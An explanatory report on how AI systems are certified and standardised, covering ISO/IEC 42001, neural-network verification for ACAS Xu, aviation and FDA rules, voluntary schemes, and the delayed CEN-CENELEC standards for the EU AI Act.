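The main standard for organisations is ISO/IEC 42001, which dates from December 2023 and applies to anyone who develops, provides or uses AI. *ISO 42001 explained*, a guide by the certifier DQS, describes ten clauses, structured like those of ISO's other management-system standards, and four annexes. The organisation must set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and correct what goes wrong. One annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where data came from. An organisation may leave out a control if it justifies doing so.

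The certification audit has two stages. The auditors first read the documents and judge whether the organisation is ready. They then interview staff and examine a sample of records to see whether people follow the procedures. If they find a serious gap, such as a required risk assessment that nobody carried out, the organisation must fix it before it gets a certificate. According to SQS's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page from a Swiss certifier, the certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year and a new certification audit at the end.

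In July, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the certifiers. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) states that certifiers must now comply with it to offer accredited certification. In the final draft, ISO (2025) barred certifiers from advising clients they certify on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and from carrying out those clients' internal audits, even under another name. The audit team as a whole must know the client's kind of AI, such as image recognition, and its field of use, such as fraud detection. The length of the audit depends partly on how many people work on the client's AI systems.

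An auditor could meet these requirements without ever having attacked a model. The draft also requires certifiers to carry insurance and adds in a note: "This is not product liability." The insurance covers losses that arise when an organisation fails to meet its duties under ISO/IEC 42001, so certifiers were evidently not expected to answer for how an AI product behaves.

A certified company can therefore sell a fragile model. In a hypothetical case, a company requires a robustness test before each release and lets the product manager choose the pass mark. The manager chooses 60% accuracy on blurred images, the model scores 62%, and a director signs a form accepting the remaining risk. An auditor could find all of this in order. A competitor that kept no records would fail the audit, even if its model scored 90%. A company can also be certified with an opaque model if it has assessed the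 opacity as a risk and decided what to do about it.

A certificate can also cover only some of a company's services. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced accredited certification for four services in November 2024 and reported a surveillance audit without findings a year later. One of the four, Amazon Bedrock, gives customers access to models from several developers. A customer learns from the certificate that AWS manages the service in an orderly way, but not how often any of those models makes mistakes.

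ISO/IEC 42001 certificates still have some value, because the records the standard requires make a company much easier to audit later. ISO's draft also allows a product certification scheme to reuse the management certificate instead of repeating the work. But the certificate does not replace EN 18286, the quality-management standard that the Commission requested for the AI Act.

### Proofs about a collision-avoidance system

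Certifying a product requires evidence about the product itself, and in one aviation case that evidence took the form of mathematical proofs. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, advises an aircraft to keep its course ("clear of conflict") or to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Engineers had calculated the advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table in less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to prove that an early prototype of these networks met written requirements.

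Each network takes five inputs, which are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks to use. Each network has 300 nodes in six hidden layers and about 13,000 weights. Because the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can write requirements directly in terms of them. For example, when the other aircraft is at least about 56,000 feet away and much slower, the network's score for "clear of conflict" must stay below a fixed limit (the lowest score marks the best advice).

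Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Simulations test only individual points, so they could miss a fault between those points, while a proof covers every point in the range.

The proof method relies on the nodes being simple. Each calculates a weighted sum and then applies the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero. For example, a toy network might output max(0, x) + max(0, −x), with the requirement that the output never exceeds 1 when x lies between −1 and 1. If only the first node is active, the output is x. If only the second is active, it is −x. If both or neither are active, x must be 0 and so is the output. The output cannot exceed 1 in any of these four cases, so the requirement holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range.

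The number of cases doubles with every node, so 300 nodes produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this growth as the main limit on the approach. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, avoids most of the cases. It searches for an input that would violate the requirement, and at first lets some nodes have outputs that don't match their inputs. It then repairs the mismatches one at a time, and splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only when repeated repairs of a node fail. Splitting on about 10% of the nodes was often enough to settle the rest. Any violating input the search finds gives the engineers a concrete example of the fault, and the requirement holds if the search rules out every possibility.

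| Requirement | Networks checked | Proved | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower aircraft: "clear of conflict" scores below the limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Aircraft directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Six requirements that each concern one network | 1 for each | 4 | 1 | 1 |

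In the last row, the network's advice was inconsistent with the original table. This confirmed a fault that simulations had also shown, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations in the second row were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may advise a turn even when the other aircraft is far away. A proof is useful only if the written requirement is right, and in this case engineers had to look at the violations to discover that it was wrong.

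Katz and colleagues also tested one network's robustness around five arbitrary inputs. At three of them, no change of up to 0.1 in any input value could alter the network's advice. At the other two, the limit was between 0.025 and 0.05. They concluded that people would have to set the acceptable limit separately for different inputs. They could prove robustness across all inputs at once only for small networks.

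A certifier could use these results as evidence, but they were not a certificate. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, so rounding errors could have made its proofs wrong. The proofs covered only the network, so whether an aircraft that follows the advice avoids a collision also depends on the sensors, the aircraft's response and the other pilot.

### How far verification has scaled

Verification tools have improved a lot since 2017. Reluplex took about 110 hours of computing time on the first requirement in the table. The annual tool competition, VNN-COMP, now includes the ACAS Xu requirements as a standard exercise, with a limit of about two minutes per case. The leading tools solve nearly all the cases. One of the most successful, α,β-CROWN, uses graphics processors and can handle some image networks with millions of parameters. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on the Reluplex method to create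 a framework for convolutional networks, the usual kind for images.

The requirements have not scaled in the same way. For image networks, the tools usually prove that no tiny change to the pixels of a particular picture alters the answer, as randomised smoothing does with high probability. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values, so there is no formula for "never miss a pedestrian" that a tool could check. The ACAS Xu engineers could write "the other aircraft is directly ahead" because direction was one of the inputs. Faster tools would not remove this obstacle, and it is even greater for a language model.

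The problem is also NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Practical cases are often much easier than the worst case, but a standard that required a proof would still need a rule for cases where the tool runs out of time, as Reluplex did for five of the 171 combinations of network and requirement.

### Aviation software rules and learned parameters

Even a network with good proofs does not fit the usual rules for aircraft software. The main standard, DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe, assumes that engineers write requirements first and then write code to meet them. As Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains, developers must connect the software's behaviour to documented requirements and show by testing that it meets each one. An assessor can trace a line of code that suppresses an alarm below 1,000 feet to the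 requirement that called for it, but nobody can do this for an individual weight in a network.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer give a second example in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. In ordinary software, testers measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run, because code that no test reaches may hide an unintended function. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can give 100% coverage without revealing anything about hidden behaviour.

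The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with what it calls learning assurance. The developer must give evidence that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained model performs well enough on new data. EASA partly developed the idea in two projects with Daedalean, a Swiss maker of flight software. The first, in 2020, proposed a W-shaped process, according to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021). Engineers usually draw the development of aircraft systems as a V, with requirements on the way down and tests on the way up. The W adds a second V for managing the data, training the model and checking what it learned.

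EASA also expects developers to state measurable limits on how much worse a model may perform on new data, and to test it on independent data that reflects real operations. The developer, however, proposes both the limits and the tests for each system. EASA asks for explanations that are understandable and relevant to their users. Where nobody can fully understand a model's logic, EASA expects other safety measures to reduce the remaining risk.

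The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started from individual products instead. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, describe a Collins function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins described the conditions in which the network would operate, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed in writing on what evidence would show compliance. The agreement covers only this function. Collins and the FAA chose the function because the pilot decides whether to follow its advice, so a mistake would do little harm.

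The choice reflects how aviation authorities regulate software. How much evidence they require depends on the software's design assurance level, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. The Collins function is at level D. EASA has said it will not initially accept machine learning at levels A or B.

Europe and the United States are also writing a joint standard, which the European body EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE International calls ARP6983. The two bodies' slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), limit the first edition to levels C and below, and to models that learn from labelled data and stop learning before they enter service. The committee had received about 1,800 comments in SAE's first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard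 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has doubts about the draft because it focuses on how developers build a model rather than on the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics of the deployed system, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and how completely the data covers the permitted inputs. Management certificates and product tests differ in the same way, and even engineers who certify products disagree about whether to assess the process or the product. The FAA seems right to want evidence about the finished model, although for a network with many inputs it will rarely get anything as strong as the ACAS Xu proofs.

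European rules are not final either. EASA issued its first proposal for detailed specifications on AI on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by 10 September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular fields of aviation. In June, EASA also released further draft guidance, which extends to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and to systems that operate with no person present.

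### Medical devices that change after approval

Aviation authorities keep the certified system fixed by refusing to certify models that learn in service. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, can approve some changes in advance.

The FDA's list of authorised AI-enabled devices has more than a thousand entries. One of the best documented is IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. The FDA authorised it in 2018 to give a result without a specialist reading the image. In the trial, Abràmoff and colleagues tested it on patients at ten primary-care sites and compared its results with those of expert graders. It detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease, against a target of 85% set before the trial, and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others, against a target of 82.5%. The 95% confidence interval for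 the detection rate ran from about 82% to 91%, so the true rate could be somewhat below the target. Still, a buyer knows what the researchers measured, on whom, and what result they had agreed to accept.

Most AI devices have not had such a trial. Their makers instead show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The threshold therefore depends on how good the older device was, and a device equivalent to a poor one will also be poor.

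A predetermined change control plan, which the company submits with its application, covers updates. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over these plans in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The table shows what the plan might contain for an invented program that looks for bleeding in brain scans.

| Part of the plan | What the company fixes in advance | Invented example |
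|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Which changes it may make | Retraining with images from two new scanner models |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release, and what result is acceptable | At least 92% of bleeds found in 400 new cases, and no loss on the old scanners |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, and how the company will control them | The new version may miss small bleeds more often, so the company tests these separately |

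The company may release a new version without another application if that version finds 94% of the bleeds and passes the other tests, but may not release it under the plan if it finds 91%. A version that also looks for tumours would fall outside the plan, however well it performed, because it would have a different purpose.

The plan lets a product change within stated limits instead of requiring it to stay fixed. Its weakness is that the more versions a company tests, the more likely one is to pass by luck. A version that really finds 90% of bleeds would still reach the 92% mark on 400 new cases about one time in ten. If a company tested 20 such versions, each on fresh cases, the chance that at least one would pass is nearly 90%. A plan can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts, or by requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed the mark. It should also require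 the company to compare each version with the one the FDA authorised. If the company compared each version only with the last one, and the plan allowed a one-point drop each time, five updates could lower the detection rate by five points.

Article 43 of the AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning. A change does not require a new assessment if the provider determined it in advance and it was part of the original assessment. This works less well for general-purpose models, because a developer can rarely list in advance everything that a new version will do differently.

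### Voluntary and national schemes

Outside regulated products, several organisations offer tests or marks for many kinds of AI. These come closest in ambition to a universal certificate, but they omit thresholds, tests of the model, or both.

Singapore's government launched AI Verify in 2022 and later released it as open-source software. Its original toolkit tests models that classify cases or predict numbers from tables and images. It runs technical tests of fairness, explainability and robustness, and uses checklists for areas such as human oversight and accountability. The developer usually runs the tests itself and gets a report with no overall pass or fail. AI Verify expressly does not guarantee that a tested system is safe or free from bias. For explainability, the toolkit calculates Shapley values, among other things. Two companies that use the same settings can therefore get comparable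 figures, but what the figures mean still depends on the convention used to calculate them. A separate toolkit, Project Moonshot, tests language models with benchmarks and red teaming.

The IEEE awards its CertifAIEd mark to products and services that meet criteria for transparency, accountability, privacy and algorithmic bias. Trained assessors mainly review documents and other evidence that the organisation supplies, and an independent certifier decides whether to award the mark. Which criteria apply depends on the product's ethical risks. The criteria specify the kind of evidence required, but they set no maximum error rate or minimum faithfulness score that applies to all products. The IEEE also certifies people as assessors under the same name, so buyers must check whether "CertifAIEd" refers to a product or a person.

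Since 2021, the French national metrology and testing laboratory, LNE, has offered certification of the processes a company uses to design, develop, evaluate and maintain AI functions. Its requirements are more specific to engineering than those of ISO/IEC 42001, since they cover the work on a function from the customer's needs through data and testing to maintenance. But the company and its customers still decide how well a given function must perform. LNE also tests AI systems, and its test reports, unlike its process certificate, are evidence about the system itself.

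| Scheme | Tests the model | Reviews documents | Certifies | Sets a performance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | Yes | The management system | No |
| AI Verify | Yes | Yes, by checklist | Nothing; it produces a report | No |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Not as a rule | Yes | A product or service, or a person | No common numerical one |
| LNE's process certificate | No; it checks how the company tests | Yes | The process | No; the company sets its own |

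A scheme for all sectors could hardly set thresholds, but harm comes when buyers assume that a product with a mark has met one. An AI Verify report is probably the most useful of the four to a buyer with technical staff, who can compare the figures with the buyer's needs. A buyer without such staff will find a mark easier to read, but it contains less information about the product.

### What the certifiable products have in common

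The products that regulators can assess well all operate within stated bounds. ACAS Xu receives five numbers in known ranges, and IDx-DR receives photographs of the retina from a specified type of camera. In January 2026, the company SeeTrue (2026) announced that its software for finding prohibited items in cabin baggage had passed the European Civil Aviation Conference's common evaluation process. The certificate covers use with two named scanners. Another scanner might produce slightly different images, so an airport with a different model would have to wait for another evaluation.

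The main hazards are also known in advance. A collision-avoidance system may fail to warn or may warn needlessly, and a screening program may miss a knife or stop a harmless bag. Assessors can count both kinds of error, and someone with legal authority sets, or at least approves, the acceptable number. European authorities keep most of the detection requirements for screening equipment secret because a published miss rate would help smugglers. Passengers therefore have to trust a threshold they cannot see, although it is the same for every supplier.

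The assessors also had right answers to compare with, which matters at least as much as the other conditions. For ACAS Xu, they had the table that the networks imitate, and for the Collins network, the algorithm it replaces. Expert graders supplied the answers for IDx-DR, and a tester who packs a bag knows whether it contains a knife. In this respect the cases resemble the cipher, although graders can disagree and an algorithm can be wrong.

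None of these cases required anyone to determine what a network computes internally. Regulators accepted opaque models where they could measure the errors and limit the damage. They have been slowest to accept such models where an error could be catastrophic, which is also where an agreed test of interpretability would be most useful.

The same language model could be certifiable for one use and not for another. If a hospital uses it only to sort referral letters among twelve departments, staff can compare its choices with those of experienced clerks, identify the main danger (an urgent letter in the wrong queue) and set a maximum rate for that error. An assessor could certify that use, provided the hospital keeps using the same version of the model. If the hospital lets patients ask the model whatever they like, it no longer has a list of permitted inputs, a complete list of hazards or a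 right answer for every question.

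## How AI standards are negotiated and why they are late

Standards for the AI Act have to suit every kind of high-risk system, from one that marks exams to one that screens visa applications, so the people drafting them can't rely on the narrow bounds that made ACAS Xu and IDx-DR testable. The standards bodies of more than thirty countries also have a say in the text.

### From request to citation

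The European Commission requests standards for the AI Act, and JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, then drafts them. In its working groups, an editor circulates a text, experts comment on it, and the editor proposes an answer to each comment. Experts who disagree with an answer can ask the group to reconsider it at a meeting. Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law, but cannot vote.

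The draft must then be checked against the law. The European Commission often hires consultants for this, but it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that its own staff would assess the AI standards. The staff use the consultants' checklist, which requires that a standard leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests be reproducible. A draft on record-keeping can meet those conditions much more easily than one on robustness. The check now comes before the public enquiry, so countries should no longer vote on a text that the Commission later rejects.

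In the enquiry, national standards bodies have twelve weeks to comment and vote, and anyone in a member country may send comments through its national body. To approve the draft, enough countries must vote in favour, and they must represent enough of the members' combined population. The committee then works through the comments, and the countries vote formally on the final text. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, which the Commission can then cite in the Official Journal.

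The quality-management standard, EN 18286, was the first to get through all these stages. Its enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft failed because too few countries voted for it and they represented too little of the population. It also drew 1,288 comments. The committee set aside five days in London in March to discuss the replies to comments that experts still disputed. By July, Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, listed EN 18286 as published on its page *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The Commission has since cited the standard, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

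### Missed deadlines and a shortcut

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of 30 April 2025. The AI Act did not become law until 2024, so the Commission had to replace the request in 2025 with one that matched the final text. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together. No standard was finished by the April deadline.

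In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the two main measures. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups received them for information and final comments. If countries approved a draft at the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next edition.

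By then, the experts were debating working methods, participation rules and governance heatedly, according to Smith in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*. Smith attributes these debates to a conflict between speed and the need for technical soundness and broad agreement. The October measures clearly favoured speed. An expert could lose influence over a draft after two years of work, and a country could approve a text, point out a mistake in it and see the mistake published anyway.

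CEN and CENELEC reply that they consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental groups, that every draft still goes through a public enquiry, and that the measures are temporary. They can skip the formal vote only after a positive enquiry, which EN 18286 did not have. In May 2026 another of the committee's drafts still cited EN 18286 with the prefix "FprEN", which CEN uses for texts that go to a formal vote.

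### Where the drafts stood in December 2026

The draft trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229, matters most for robustness, but sources disagree about its parts. It originally had two, the first on logging, transparency and human oversight, and the second on accuracy and robustness. The *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, still cites the second part under that title.

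The committee split up the framework in 2026. In March, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry in the Serbian catalogue, listed transparency and human oversight together in a part of their own. By July, Luxembourg's list had logging as part 1, transparency as part 2 and human oversight as part 3. Accuracy and robustness are now separate parts, with accuracy listed as part 4 in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* and robustness as part 5 in the *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, the German standards body. Some confusion comes from DIN's half-updated entry for part 2, which is still titled "Accuracy and robustness" although its abstract describes a document about transparency.

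The table gives the last stage that the catalogues and Luxembourg's July list record for each document, as of early December 2026.

| Document | Subject | Last recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published and cited |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Sent to enquiry on 7 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Sent to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
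| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Enquiry, until 7 October 2026 in Germany |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft, in a German edition dated January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Listed as a project, no stage given |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | German project opened on 4 August 2026, no draft listed |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | In development in July 2026 |
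| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development in July 2026 |

These entries show when enquiries opened, but not how countries voted. CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is the May draft of prEN 18228. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) marks the German edition of that draft as withdrawn, but the committee has not necessarily abandoned the European standard. The groups working on bias and datasets had aimed to give the Commission their drafts by 15 June, and either draft may have progressed since July.

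CEN and CENELEC will evidently miss their late-2026 target for at least some of these documents. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the logging part, *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists a publication date of 30 May 2027.

Standards on organisational processes are generally being finished before those that depend most on measurement. The first standard covers how a company organises its work, and the drafts that reached enquiry next cover risk management, cybersecurity, record-keeping and human oversight. Accuracy, robustness, bias and data quality are last or close to last. Cybersecurity is a partial exception to this pattern because its draft includes technical measures as well as organisational ones.

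Work on robustness even seems to have moved backwards. In December 2025 the committee expected to send the combined draft on accuracy and robustness to enquiry on 11 February 2026. In February it was preparing to submit that draft to the Commission for assessment. Six months later DIN opened a new project for robustness alone. The timing suggests that the combined draft ran into problems during or soon after the assessment, though the catalogue entries don't explain the split.

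### Why the standards are late

The original deadline was probably never realistic. It allowed 23 months, but a European standard takes six years on average, according to Commission figures reported in The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. EN 18286 missed the Commission's deadline but was faster than average, taking a little over three years from the first request to publication. The committee had a head start, though, because CEN and CENELEC had set it up in June 2021.

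Most of the time spent on EN 18286 went into drafting. About 29 months passed between the request and the start of the enquiry. The enquiry, the failed vote, the 1,288 comments and publication together took at most nine more months. Getting countries to agree therefore explains only part of the delay.

Reaching agreement inside the committee also takes time. In late 2025, the working group finishing the risk-management draft had to review more than 400 requests for reconsideration, ETUC reported that December. At five minutes each, the requests would take more than 33 hours of meetings, and experts had already reviewed the underlying comments once. A smaller committee would have had fewer requests to discuss, but it might have faced more objections at the enquiry from people it had not heard from earlier.

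The drafters also had no model to copy, because the AI Act requires things that no international standard covered. In November 2025 CEN and CENELEC could put ISO/IEC 42001 to an enquiry for adoption without drafting a new text, but it could not replace EN 18286, partly because its concept of risk differs from the Act's.

ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, including harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects disabled applicants, who rarely sue, a company that considers only its own objectives might rate the risk as low. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants counts whether or not they sue. ISO/IEC 42001 narrows this gap by also requiring companies to assess effects on people, but a company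 can meet that requirement and still decide for itself how much such harm matters.

Fundamental rights are particularly hard to write standards for. Drafters of a lift standard can use accident records and decades of engineering practice to decide how strong a cable must be. Nobody has comparable experience of deciding how many unjust rejections by a hiring tool are acceptable, and many people would object to a committee of technical experts making that decision at all.

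The immature science of testing better explains why some standards are being finished before others than why the standards are late overall. Tamponi and colleagues found that the planned standards did not yet offer the range of technical options for robustness that the Commission had requested. The drafters could hardly have copied these options from the research literature, because researchers still disagree about which attacks to test and how much an attack may change the input.

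Record-keeping raises no such scientific problem, but the logging part went to enquiry more than 15 months after the due date in iTeh's catalogue. That delay may be partly due to the original plan, which tied logging to transparency and human oversight. The cybersecurity draft was just over eight months late, according to the dates in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. The Commission had reviewed an earlier version in 2025 and required a series of improvements, and the drafting team had to rewrite it comprehensively.

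In November 2025 the Commission told the committee that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. This is plausible, even though Smith describes JTC 21 as the largest committee anyone in European standardisation has seen, with hundreds of experts. Most people who know AI law or management systems can't write a reproducible robustness test, and those who can are in demand elsewhere. The group working on datasets was also asking for more contributions at about the same time. But the Commission has its own reasons to blame a shortage of experts, because it sent its first request before the law was final and changed the request two years later, which more engineers would not have prevented.

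The hardest explanation to test is that companies deliberately delayed the standards. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to apply the rules for high-risk systems only once standards and other support were available, which gave companies that disliked the rules a reason to delay. Other companies wanted the standards soon so that they could plan their products. The minutes that might show who held up which draft are confidential, and public evidence doesn't establish that companies stalled the work. The short deadline and the lack of a legal precedent seem enough to explain why even the easier standards were late.

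### Disputes over participation and secrecy

Companies may still have too much influence on what the standards require. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work on the standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, and make participation more balanced.

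The Commission replied that, in a survey of the committee, more than half of the experts came from civil society, public authorities or universities, or were independent. However, only 146 of the 195 people eligible had answered. If just over half of those 146 came from outside industry and the other 49 all worked for companies, the true share from outside industry would be about 38%. The survey can't rule out this extreme case. The number of experts is also a poor measure of influence, because an expert whose employer pays for full-time work on a draft can do more than one who attends an occasional meeting. An "independent" expert may also have corporate clients, which is why the campaigners want consultants to disclose them.

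The Commission also argues that industry should have a central role, since companies have much of the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. The trade union confederation ETUC (2025) also calls standard-setting "an activity primarily for business and by business", but says others must be able to take part when the subject requires it. Standards that affect how employers select and monitor workers surely require this wider participation.

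Other groups have some positions of influence. ETUC leads the committee's task group on inclusiveness, and Small Business Standards, an association of small firms, leads the working group for risk and quality management. The EU also funds their participation through operating grants, which average €1.37 million a year for the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC. The grants cover all their standards work, not only AI. The Commission acknowledges that long procedures and the cost of taking part still make it hard for such groups to contribute.

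Secrecy makes it harder to settle these arguments. The CEN and CENELEC code of conduct bars participants from revealing who said what, or who they work for, without consent. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, so the Commission says it has no affiliations to disclose. Keeping individual remarks private may help experts speak freely, since their employers can't be held to everything they say, but that hardly justifies hiding who employs them.

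The two sides also disagree about what follows from the Court of Justice's March 2024 ruling in case C-588/21 P. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for access to harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety. The Commission refused because it wanted to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which hold the copyright and sell the documents. The Court ruled for the organisations, holding that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the requested standards.

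Corporate Europe Observatory argues that harmonised standards and their development must therefore be open and transparent. The Commission answers that a standard has legal effects only after citation, so the ruling doesn't cover drafts, minutes or lists of experts. On that reading, the public has a right to see EN 18286 but not the drafts of the other AI standards. In Germany, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists the draft on human oversight from €105.20.

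The Commission's distinction makes legal sense, because nobody can rely on a draft to show compliance, but it gives the public free access only once the text is settled. After citation, the main way to challenge a standard is a formal objection, which only a member state or the European Parliament can raise. People can comment earlier, during the public enquiry, but a small charity that wanted to read all the drafts might have to buy several of them or find out how each national body provides access.

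Free access would also reduce the income of standards bodies that depend on sales, so someone would have to replace it. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a reform that would make standards developed under EU law available free of charge in dedicated repositories. The proposal would also strengthen the duty to include small firms, civil society, universities and public authorities, and cut the average development time to four years. Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed to it. Wider participation and faster work may conflict, as they did in JTC 21.

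On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission had stressed in an earlier reply to her inquiry that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with their own rules, and that it may not interfere in the technical content. But publishing the names of experts' employers would not change the technical content. The Commission's standardisation request already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have included different groups, so the Commission could probably ask for experts' affiliations in a similar way.

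### Standards work outside Europe

Agreement is harder still between countries with different laws. The main international committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, had published 44 AI standards by July 2026 and was working on 48 more. Because the participating countries' laws differ so much, its documents have to leave out much of what any one country requires. Its draft on logging, ISO/IEC 24970, describes common capabilities for recording events. JTC 21's draft refers to it and adds duties drawn from the AI Act. For example, if a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its cause.

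The United States has no federal law like the AI Act for such standards to support. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary. It divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and each organisation decides how much risk to accept. NIST does not issue certificates for it.

In 2025 NIST also began to prepare "zero drafts", early texts for possible standards on subjects such as testing and the documentation of models and datasets. NIST collects comments on each text and then offers it to private standards bodies, which may change it before they agree on a standard. This could shorten the drafting stage, which took most of the time for EN 18286, but it would not resolve disagreements about what a standard is for. For example, in July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate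 change from its framework, while JTC 21 was writing a standard on bias.

China has gone further than either in setting pass marks. TC260-003, a 2024 document from its national cybersecurity standards committee, preceded a national standard on generative AI that took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document requires providers to test a model on at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. But each provider builds its own question bank, so scores from different companies may not be comparable.

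The Chinese thresholds also serve to limit content that violates "core socialist values", an aim that European drafters do not share. Such content is the first category of risk in TC260-003 and includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system. The European logging draft defines harm as injury to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights, which include freedom of expression. If a user asks for the best arguments for ending one-party rule, a Chinese tester could count a full answer as a failure, but a European tester would have no reason to.

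The chair of JTC 21 took part in a forum on AI standards in Shanghai in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC. Experts from Europe and China might well agree on how many questions to ask a model, how to sample them and how to report refusals, but they are much less likely to agree on which questions it should refuse.

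## Complying with the law when no standard test exists

In early December 2026, a company preparing to sell a high-risk AI system in the European Union could follow one cited standard, on quality management, but none on accuracy or robustness. Its legal duties start on a fixed date whether or not more standards are available. Until they are, the company has to work from the wording of the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July.

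### What Articles 13, 15 and 17 require

The Omnibus left Articles 13 and 15 unchanged and replaced one paragraph of Article 17. The quotations in the table come from the Omnibus and from two pages of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, *Article 13* and *Article 15*.

| Provision | Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 13(1) | "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret an output | How well deployers must understand it, and who tests this |
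| 13(3) | Information "relevant to explain its output", where applicable | How faithful an explanation must be |
| 15(1) | An "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The metric and the minimum |
| 15(1) | Systems must "perform consistently" throughout their lifecycle | How much decline is tolerable |
| 15(4) | "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies | Which errors to test, and what counts as possible |
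| 15(5) | "resilient" against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities | Which attacks, and how skilled an attacker |
| 17(2) | Proportionate to the provider's size, with the necessary "degree of rigour" | How much less a small company may do |

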